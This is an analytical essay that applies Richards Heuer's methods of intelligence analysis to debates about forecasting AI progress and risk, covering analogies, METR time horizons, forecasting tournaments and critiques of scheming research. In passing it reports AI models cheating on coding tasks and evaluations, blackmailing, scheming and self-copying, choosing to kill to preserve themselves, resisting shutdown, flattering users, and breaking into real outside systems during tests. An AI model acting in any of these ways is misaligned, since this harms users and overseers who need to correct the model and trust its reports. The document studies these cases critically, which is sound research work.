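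Yudkowsky accepts these results but doubts that they carry over to AI. A student's next essay is much like the last twenty, but people forecasting AI first have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare it with. A LessWrong user called taw grouped belief in an intelligence explosion with other beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson chose the transitions to farming and industry. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the start of design by human minds, which suggest a break with everything before. Each class gives a different forecast, and people can always say afterward which one was right. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" and would rather reason about causes, even if that yields only vague predictions.

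Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection. He sees the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. He argues that all such reasoning uses abstractions, which keep some details and drop others, and that what matters is how well grounded the abstractions are. He had made the same argument in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, where he said that comparing a hammer with a mask by color and texture is superficial if the question is how hard the hammer is to carry around, but exactly right if the question is how it would look on a wall.

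Yudkowsky answered in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word, "singularity", almost completes Hanson's argument by itself. He gave the example of predicting that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock, which someone could do by noting that other people who drank it died, or by working out what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method could give the right answer even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Hanson responded that his abstractions came from research on economic growth, where thousands of people had tested them over decades.

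Hanson's abstractions had the better record by his own standard, since "optimization" and "self-improvement" had hardly any record as forecasting tools. But his forecast depends on transitions between growth modes, and economists have much less data on those than on ordinary growth. Yudkowsky's method also lacked data. Chemists can predict the effect of an unfamiliar poison because they have studied many similar molecules, but in 2008 nobody had studied the parts of a self-improving AI.

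Heuer's test requires two cases to match in all *relevant* respects. Deciding which respects are relevant takes a little theory, just as it does in situational logic, so this dispute still arises under the test.

### Evolution or upbringing

Two analogies for how AI acquires its goals lead to opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Evolution selected animals for having surviving descendants, but it would have been hard to predict from this that people would enjoy ice cream or peacocks would grow enormous tails. They argue that the preferences of a trained AI will be just as hard to predict, and very unlikely to match ours.

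Barnett and colleagues agree that evolution and AI training both make repeated adjustments according to some measure of success, but they see little other resemblance. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's numerical settings to improve its score. Evolution can change only genes, which contain little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Barnett and colleagues therefore prefer to compare training with human learning, which acts directly on the connections that produce behavior. As an example, they say that someone raised in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

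The main likenesses and differences are these:

| | Evolution | Human learning | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which affect how a brain develops | Connections in the brain | The network's numerical settings |
| What guides the changes | Survival and reproduction | Experience, together with inborn drives | A score that developers choose |
| Starting point | The genes of earlier generations | A brain that evolution has already shaped | Usually random settings |
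| Source of human values | None | Inborn drives and other people | Human writing and developers' feedback |

The first row favors Barnett and colleagues. If the problem with evolution is that it controls behavior only through genes, developers don't have that problem. But the third row weakens their analogy. A child who is learning morality already cares about approval, fairness and pain, so a successful upbringing doesn't show that the same lessons would work on a network that started without these concerns. Training on human writing may make up for some of the difference, though learning to predict what people write about their values is not obviously the same as having those values.

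The two sides also disagree about how to interpret misbehavior by existing AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that antisemitism and cheating are distinctly human. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but it doesn't establish their claim that "you do get what you train for", because a model that cheats to pass a test may have learned to do exactly what it was rewarded for, but not what its developers wanted.

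Heuer recommends using analogies to suggest hypotheses to test. If training is like evolution, a model may behave well in training because of a preference that leads to different behavior in new surroundings, as a taste for sugar does once ice cream is available. If training is more like upbringing, what a model learns should usually carry over to new situations in ways that people can predict from the training data. The two analogies could each fit different models, or different habits in the same model.

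### "But AI is different"

Barnett and colleagues also point out that cars, planes and electricity became safer as people used them and fixed the problems they found. A common reply is that AI is different because no earlier technology could outthink the people trying to fix it.

Critics complain that this reply is too easy. Whatever precedent someone offers, a defender of the AI risk argument can imagine a future system powerful enough to make it irrelevant, or intelligent enough to get around any obstacle it involved. Since nobody has specified the system in detail, the defender can make it differ from past cases in whatever way is needed, so critics again call the argument unfalsifiable. They add that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to output, though both are past events. They think predictions about a system with no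 precedent deserve even less confidence.

Defenders of conceptual arguments answer that history is useful for some questions and not others. The spread of earlier technologies may be a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI. But they think it would be odd to conclude that AI can't automate all mental work because electricity and television didn't, when it is much clearer how AI could. For a question such as whether AI might disempower humanity, they see no good alternative to conceptual reasoning, though they accept that it can easily go wrong in either direction.

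Heuer's Gulf War example suggests that this reply needs to be specific. "The terrain is different" was a good answer to the Vietnam analogy, while "this war is different" would have been a poor one. Likewise, "AI is different" is a weak reply until someone names the difference and explains why it would change the outcome. Repeated fixing made cars safer partly because a faulty car does not perform better when engineers test it. An AI that could recognize a safety test and behave better during it would differ in an important way, and researchers can check whether a given AI does this.

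### Testing analogies and base rates

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether experts forecast better when they use analogies systematically. The experts listed past cases similar to a new conflict, rated how similar each case was, and matched each case's outcome to the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers. Across eight conflicts, experts without the procedure were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts made with it were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

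This fits Heuer's advice to know many cases and to know them well, although the experts in the best group may have been better informed to begin with. It also suggests a limit for AI, because nobody has direct experience of anything very close to superintelligent AI, whereas plenty of people have been through a labor dispute or a diplomatic crisis. Even with the procedure, more than half of the forecasts were wrong.

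There is more direct evidence about AI from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast various dangers and technologies. Some were experts in the relevant fields. Others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, who are known for starting from base rates. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scores the 38 questions that had been settled by then. The AI questions included three standard tests of language models and the date when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The forecasters gave what actually happened these probabilities:

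| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is weak evidence that base rates were to blame, because the tournament compared people rather than methods, and the four outcomes are too closely related to count as four independent tests. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

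Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well for those questions, but it would have been very inaccurate for AI's test scores. Which simple rule works depends on the question, so forecasters again have to choose a reference class.

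The tournament also compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their beliefs about the long-term risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither optimists nor pessimists can claim that the better forecasters agreed with them.

A base rate has since failed in a more extreme way in mathematics. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AIs, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved in November 2026 with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859, so anyone who forecast each year that it would stay unproved would have been right for more than 160 years. The old rate described how fast people solved such problems, and it stopped being a good guide once AI could solve them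 too.

djbinder thinks this wave of solutions has no precedent in the history of science and suggests, as perhaps the closest analogy, what professional Go players went through after the AI program AlphaGo. He then points out where the analogy fails. Go players can go on competing with each other however strong the machines become, whereas a theorem stays proved once somebody has proved it. This is the use of comparison that Heuer recommends, since the difference tells us more about what mathematicians face than the likeness does.

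These results bear on forecasts of capability. No one can still dismiss the possibility of AI outdoing experts at difficult intellectual work on the grounds that it has never happened. The results are not direct evidence about risk, because an AI's ability to prove theorems doesn't show what it would try to do if it had more power.

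## Data immersion in empirical arguments

Some people distrust theories and precedents and would rather look at what AI systems do. They might read thousands of logs of agents at work, or plot years of test results, and wait for a pattern to emerge. Heuer called this data immersion and thought less of it than of the other three strategies.

### Why information cannot speak for itself

In his chapter for the CIA, Heuer reports that some analysts immerse themselves in data because they think objectivity requires suppressing their own opinions. He objects that information "cannot speak for itself", because analysts interpret it through their assumptions about how people and organizations behave. These assumptions also determine which items seem relevant. Analysts cannot get rid of their assumptions, but they can state them for others to challenge.

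dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives an unintended illustration. The post concerns a graph of AI capability by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. dprkay worried that the graph's trend lines framed things too strongly "when the data could speak for itself", and made a version without them. Further versions followed, including one for public models only and one with new trend lines. dprkay already expected Anthropic's Mythos models to have brought a jump followed by faster progress, and found that the points fit this quite well. They also fit METR's lines.

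Immersion is still the right way to start on an unfamiliar subject, because an analyst needs some knowledge before forming hypotheses. Heuer regards this as absorbing information rather than analyzing it. A researcher who had never read an agent's logs might not consider that the agent could have disabled a shutdown script merely because it was in the way.

Whether to trust the resulting impression depends on the subject. Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, reports that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agree that intuition works well only when the environment is predictable and the person has learned its regularities through repeated exposure and feedback. Someone who reads coding logs every day gets such feedback on guesses about which tasks an agent will finish, but nobody gets it on guesses about whether agents would seize power.

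### More data and more confidence

Heuer's evidence against relying on data collection comes partly from medicine. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka (1978) asked people who were diagnosing illnesses to describe their methods. Those who stressed thorough data collection were significantly less accurate than those who stressed other methods, such as forming and testing hypotheses. More thorough histories and examinations did not improve accuracy either. Heuer calls the subjects doctors in chapter 4 and medical students in chapter 5. The finding is only a correlation, and people who are bad at diagnosis may collect more data because they are unsure.

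The psychologist Paul Slovic varied the amount of data directly in an experiment that Heuer describes in chapter 5. Slovic showed eight experienced horse-race handicappers a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record. Each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables he would most want to know. Slovic then gave them real data on 40 past races, without identifying the horses. They predicted the top five horses in each race four times, with more variables each time, and stated their confidence as a percentage.

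As the eight handicappers received more data, their average accuracy stayed the same. Three got worse, two got better, and three did not change, but all eight became steadily more confident. Their confidence matched their accuracy when they had five variables and exceeded it when they had more. In a similar experiment, 32 psychologists read a person's case file in four parts and answered 25 questions about the person's personality after each part. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy barely improved.

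Eight handicappers are a small sample, and they had already picked the five variables they considered most useful, so the remaining variables had less to add. Heuer thinks new data help when they correct an important fact or show which facts matter, whereas more detail on familiar points mainly adds confidence. By this reasoning, a researcher would learn little from another thousand logs of an agent doing the same kind of task, but could learn much more from a few logs in which the shutdown order came after the agent had finished.

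### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR calculates it. People first do a set of software and research tasks, which shows how long each task takes a human expert. An AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, $t$. One way to write the curve is

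$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log_2 t)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted for each model. The chance is 50% when $t = 2^{a/b}$, and this is the model's time horizon. A 12-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that anyone could rely on it for such tasks. If $b$ were 0.7, for example, the model would reach an 80% chance only on tasks about a quarter as long.

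An empirical argument tests a hypothesis if someone has said beforehand what data the hypothesis predicts. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, did this with arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress was only somewhat faster than before. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, and there was no very large jump.

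Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes an error in the other direction. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Someone who had only collected charts of AI progress could have explained either outcome afterward. But the new measurement was a weak test of the forecast, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the whole range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles (15 and 40 hours).

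The interval was wide partly because METR had few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. In June 2026 METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. An analyst can't choose between these estimates from the data alone, because the choice depends on what cheating shows about a model's abilities.

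In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

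### What it takes to extend the trend

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's Ponzi-scheme dialogue, the salesman claims that his prediction is purely empirical, since it only extends past returns to future investors. The skeptic replies that every prediction needs a theory connecting it to past observations. Nobody has observed the future payments, or that past payments lead to future ones. The payments so far are consistent with both an honest, skillful investor and a fraud, so people must choose between these theories using what else they know about investments.

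Yudkowsky applies this to the argument that future AIs will be safe because today's models behave well. A later reviewer of the dialogue looked for people who made that argument and found none. Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument but add a theory. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and attribute this to OpenAI's practice of releasing models, observing problems and fixing them. This raises the question of whether developers will still be able to observe problems in more capable models.

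The skeptic's reply applies equally to people who extend METR's trend. A 12-hour horizon would grow to about 130 hours in two years if it doubled every 210 days, and to about 510 hours if it doubled every 135 days. To choose a rate, a forecaster needs a view of what caused the past growth. A 2026 forum post, also titled *METR Time Horizons*, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) makes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. This theory about the cause could be wrong, but it gives a reason to expect the trend to change.

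Another assumption is that human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were nearly as easy for AI as tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

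The growth rate seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

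Forecasters also have to assume that the tasks resemble the work they care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from measuring different things, but the gap is a good reason not to read a horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI.

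Time horizons measure a model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone gives it a task. Risk also depends on the model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do without being asked, so even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not be enough to predict risk.

### Lessons from ape language research

Much research on propensity concerns scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected such examples without asking how often they would occur by chance.

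The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim, but he recorded every interaction and analyzed the recordings. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. One "sentence" of 16 signs was a repeated demand for an orange, and Nim may have been signing almost at random until he got the treat. Terrace spent long hours immersed in the data too, but he also used statistics and considered a rival explanation.

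Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find four faults in research on scheming. It often relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as having intentions without good grounds. In one study, for example, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous information, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but the result could also be explained by the model following instructions.

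A better control would keep an experiment's structure but change its scenario. Some studies report that a model sometimes resists shutdown when told both to finish a set of problems and to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent, conflicting instructions may explain both results.

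Researchers who do this kind of work accepted much of the criticism, but some replied that a single example can show that a failure is possible. If a developer claims that a model always follows its rules, one violation refutes the claim. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, harrymayne1 proposes using single demonstrations of capability to identify threats worth worrying about, then careful measurements of propensity to decide how much effort each threat deserves. Without those measurements, people may spend scarce money and time on the wrong threats.

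Whether to describe models as having intentions is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. Defenders of the research reply that users mostly deal with one role, the helpful assistant, so it makes sense to ask what that character wants. This seems right for predicting ordinary behavior, but a researcher would still have to show that the character stays the same in unusual situations.

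Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI, unlike apes, is improving quickly, so it can sometimes be worth releasing rough results early. They also agree that models could in theory scheme.

### Six signs of "alien drives"

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating and Grok's antisemitism belong to a list of six kinds of misbehavior that Yudkowsky and Soares give as evidence of "alien drives". The other four are:

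- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and wrote self-copying programs.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario.
- ChatGPT flattered users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues think that all six items on the list fit "human drives" better than "alien drives". Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare "alien drives" with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. The list is fairly good evidence against that theory, but it could still be poor evidence about whether the drives are alien or human.

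Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind of misbehavior has a probability of 0.6 if AIs have alien drives and 0.5 if they have human ones. Someone who starts with even odds and sees one item multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, which raises the probability of alien drives from 50% to 55%. If the six items were independent, the odds would become

$$1.2^6 \approx 2.99$$

which is a probability of 75%. Six weak items would then make a fairly strong case. But if Barnett and colleagues swapped the two likelihoods, the same list would lower the probability to 25%. A small disagreement about each item therefore becomes a large one about the conclusion.

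The multiplication is valid only if, under each hypothesis, seeing one item would not make the others more or less likely. That is doubtful here, because all the models learned from human writing and developers trained them in similar ways. Flattery and encouraging delusions might both come from training a model to please users, in which case they are closer to one item than two. If the six items had only three separate causes, and each cause counted as one item, the probability would be about 63%. Yudkowsky and Soares also chose the cases because they were bad, and Barnett and colleagues point out that such behavior is rare among the conversations that millions of people have with AI every day. Adding more cases chosen the same way would increase a reader's confidence, as more variables did for the handicappers, without necessarily making the conclusion more accurate.

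### Recklessness or concealment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) weighs rival explanations for why Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

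This is more informative than adding the incidents to a list of alarming behavior, because a reckless agent has no particular reason to hide what it did, while a scheming one does. Recklessness and scheming also call for different remedies. But Anthropic was investigating its own models, and failing to find concealment is weak evidence of its absence if the investigators were unlikely to detect it.

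Heuer advises analysts to ask, before writing that there is "no evidence" for a hypothesis, whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if it were true. In 1998, US intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. If India was hiding its preparations, the agencies should have expected to see no sign of them.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

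That test is part of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the procedure Heuer sets out in chapter 8 of his book. It has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, including unproven ones that nobody has disproved.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and things one would expect to see but doesn't.
3. Make a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and judge how well each item fits each hypothesis.
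4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Compare the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The likeliest is usually the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong.
7. Report the likelihood of every hypothesis, not just the favorite.
8. Say what future observations would change the conclusion.

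A simple table for the cybersecurity incidents might look like this. The third hypothesis and the judgments are illustrative, not Anthropic's.

| Evidence | Reckless pursuit of the task | Hidden pursuit of another goal | Honest belief in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models entered real systems | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| They discounted signs that the systems were real | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly if the signs were clear |
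| Anthropic found no concealment | Fits | Fits poorly if Anthropic could have detected it | Fits |

The first row is the most alarming but the least useful, because it fits every hypothesis. The other two favor the recklessness hypothesis, but each depends on a condition that someone could check in step 6. The table does not show whether its rows are independent, so six rows with a common cause would still look like six separate pieces of evidence.

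Controlled trials of the procedure have had mixed results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner et al., 2008) found that it reduced the tendency to favor confirming evidence, but only among people without professional experience in analysis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the procedure with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. The researchers reduced the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then combining the estimates of several analysts.
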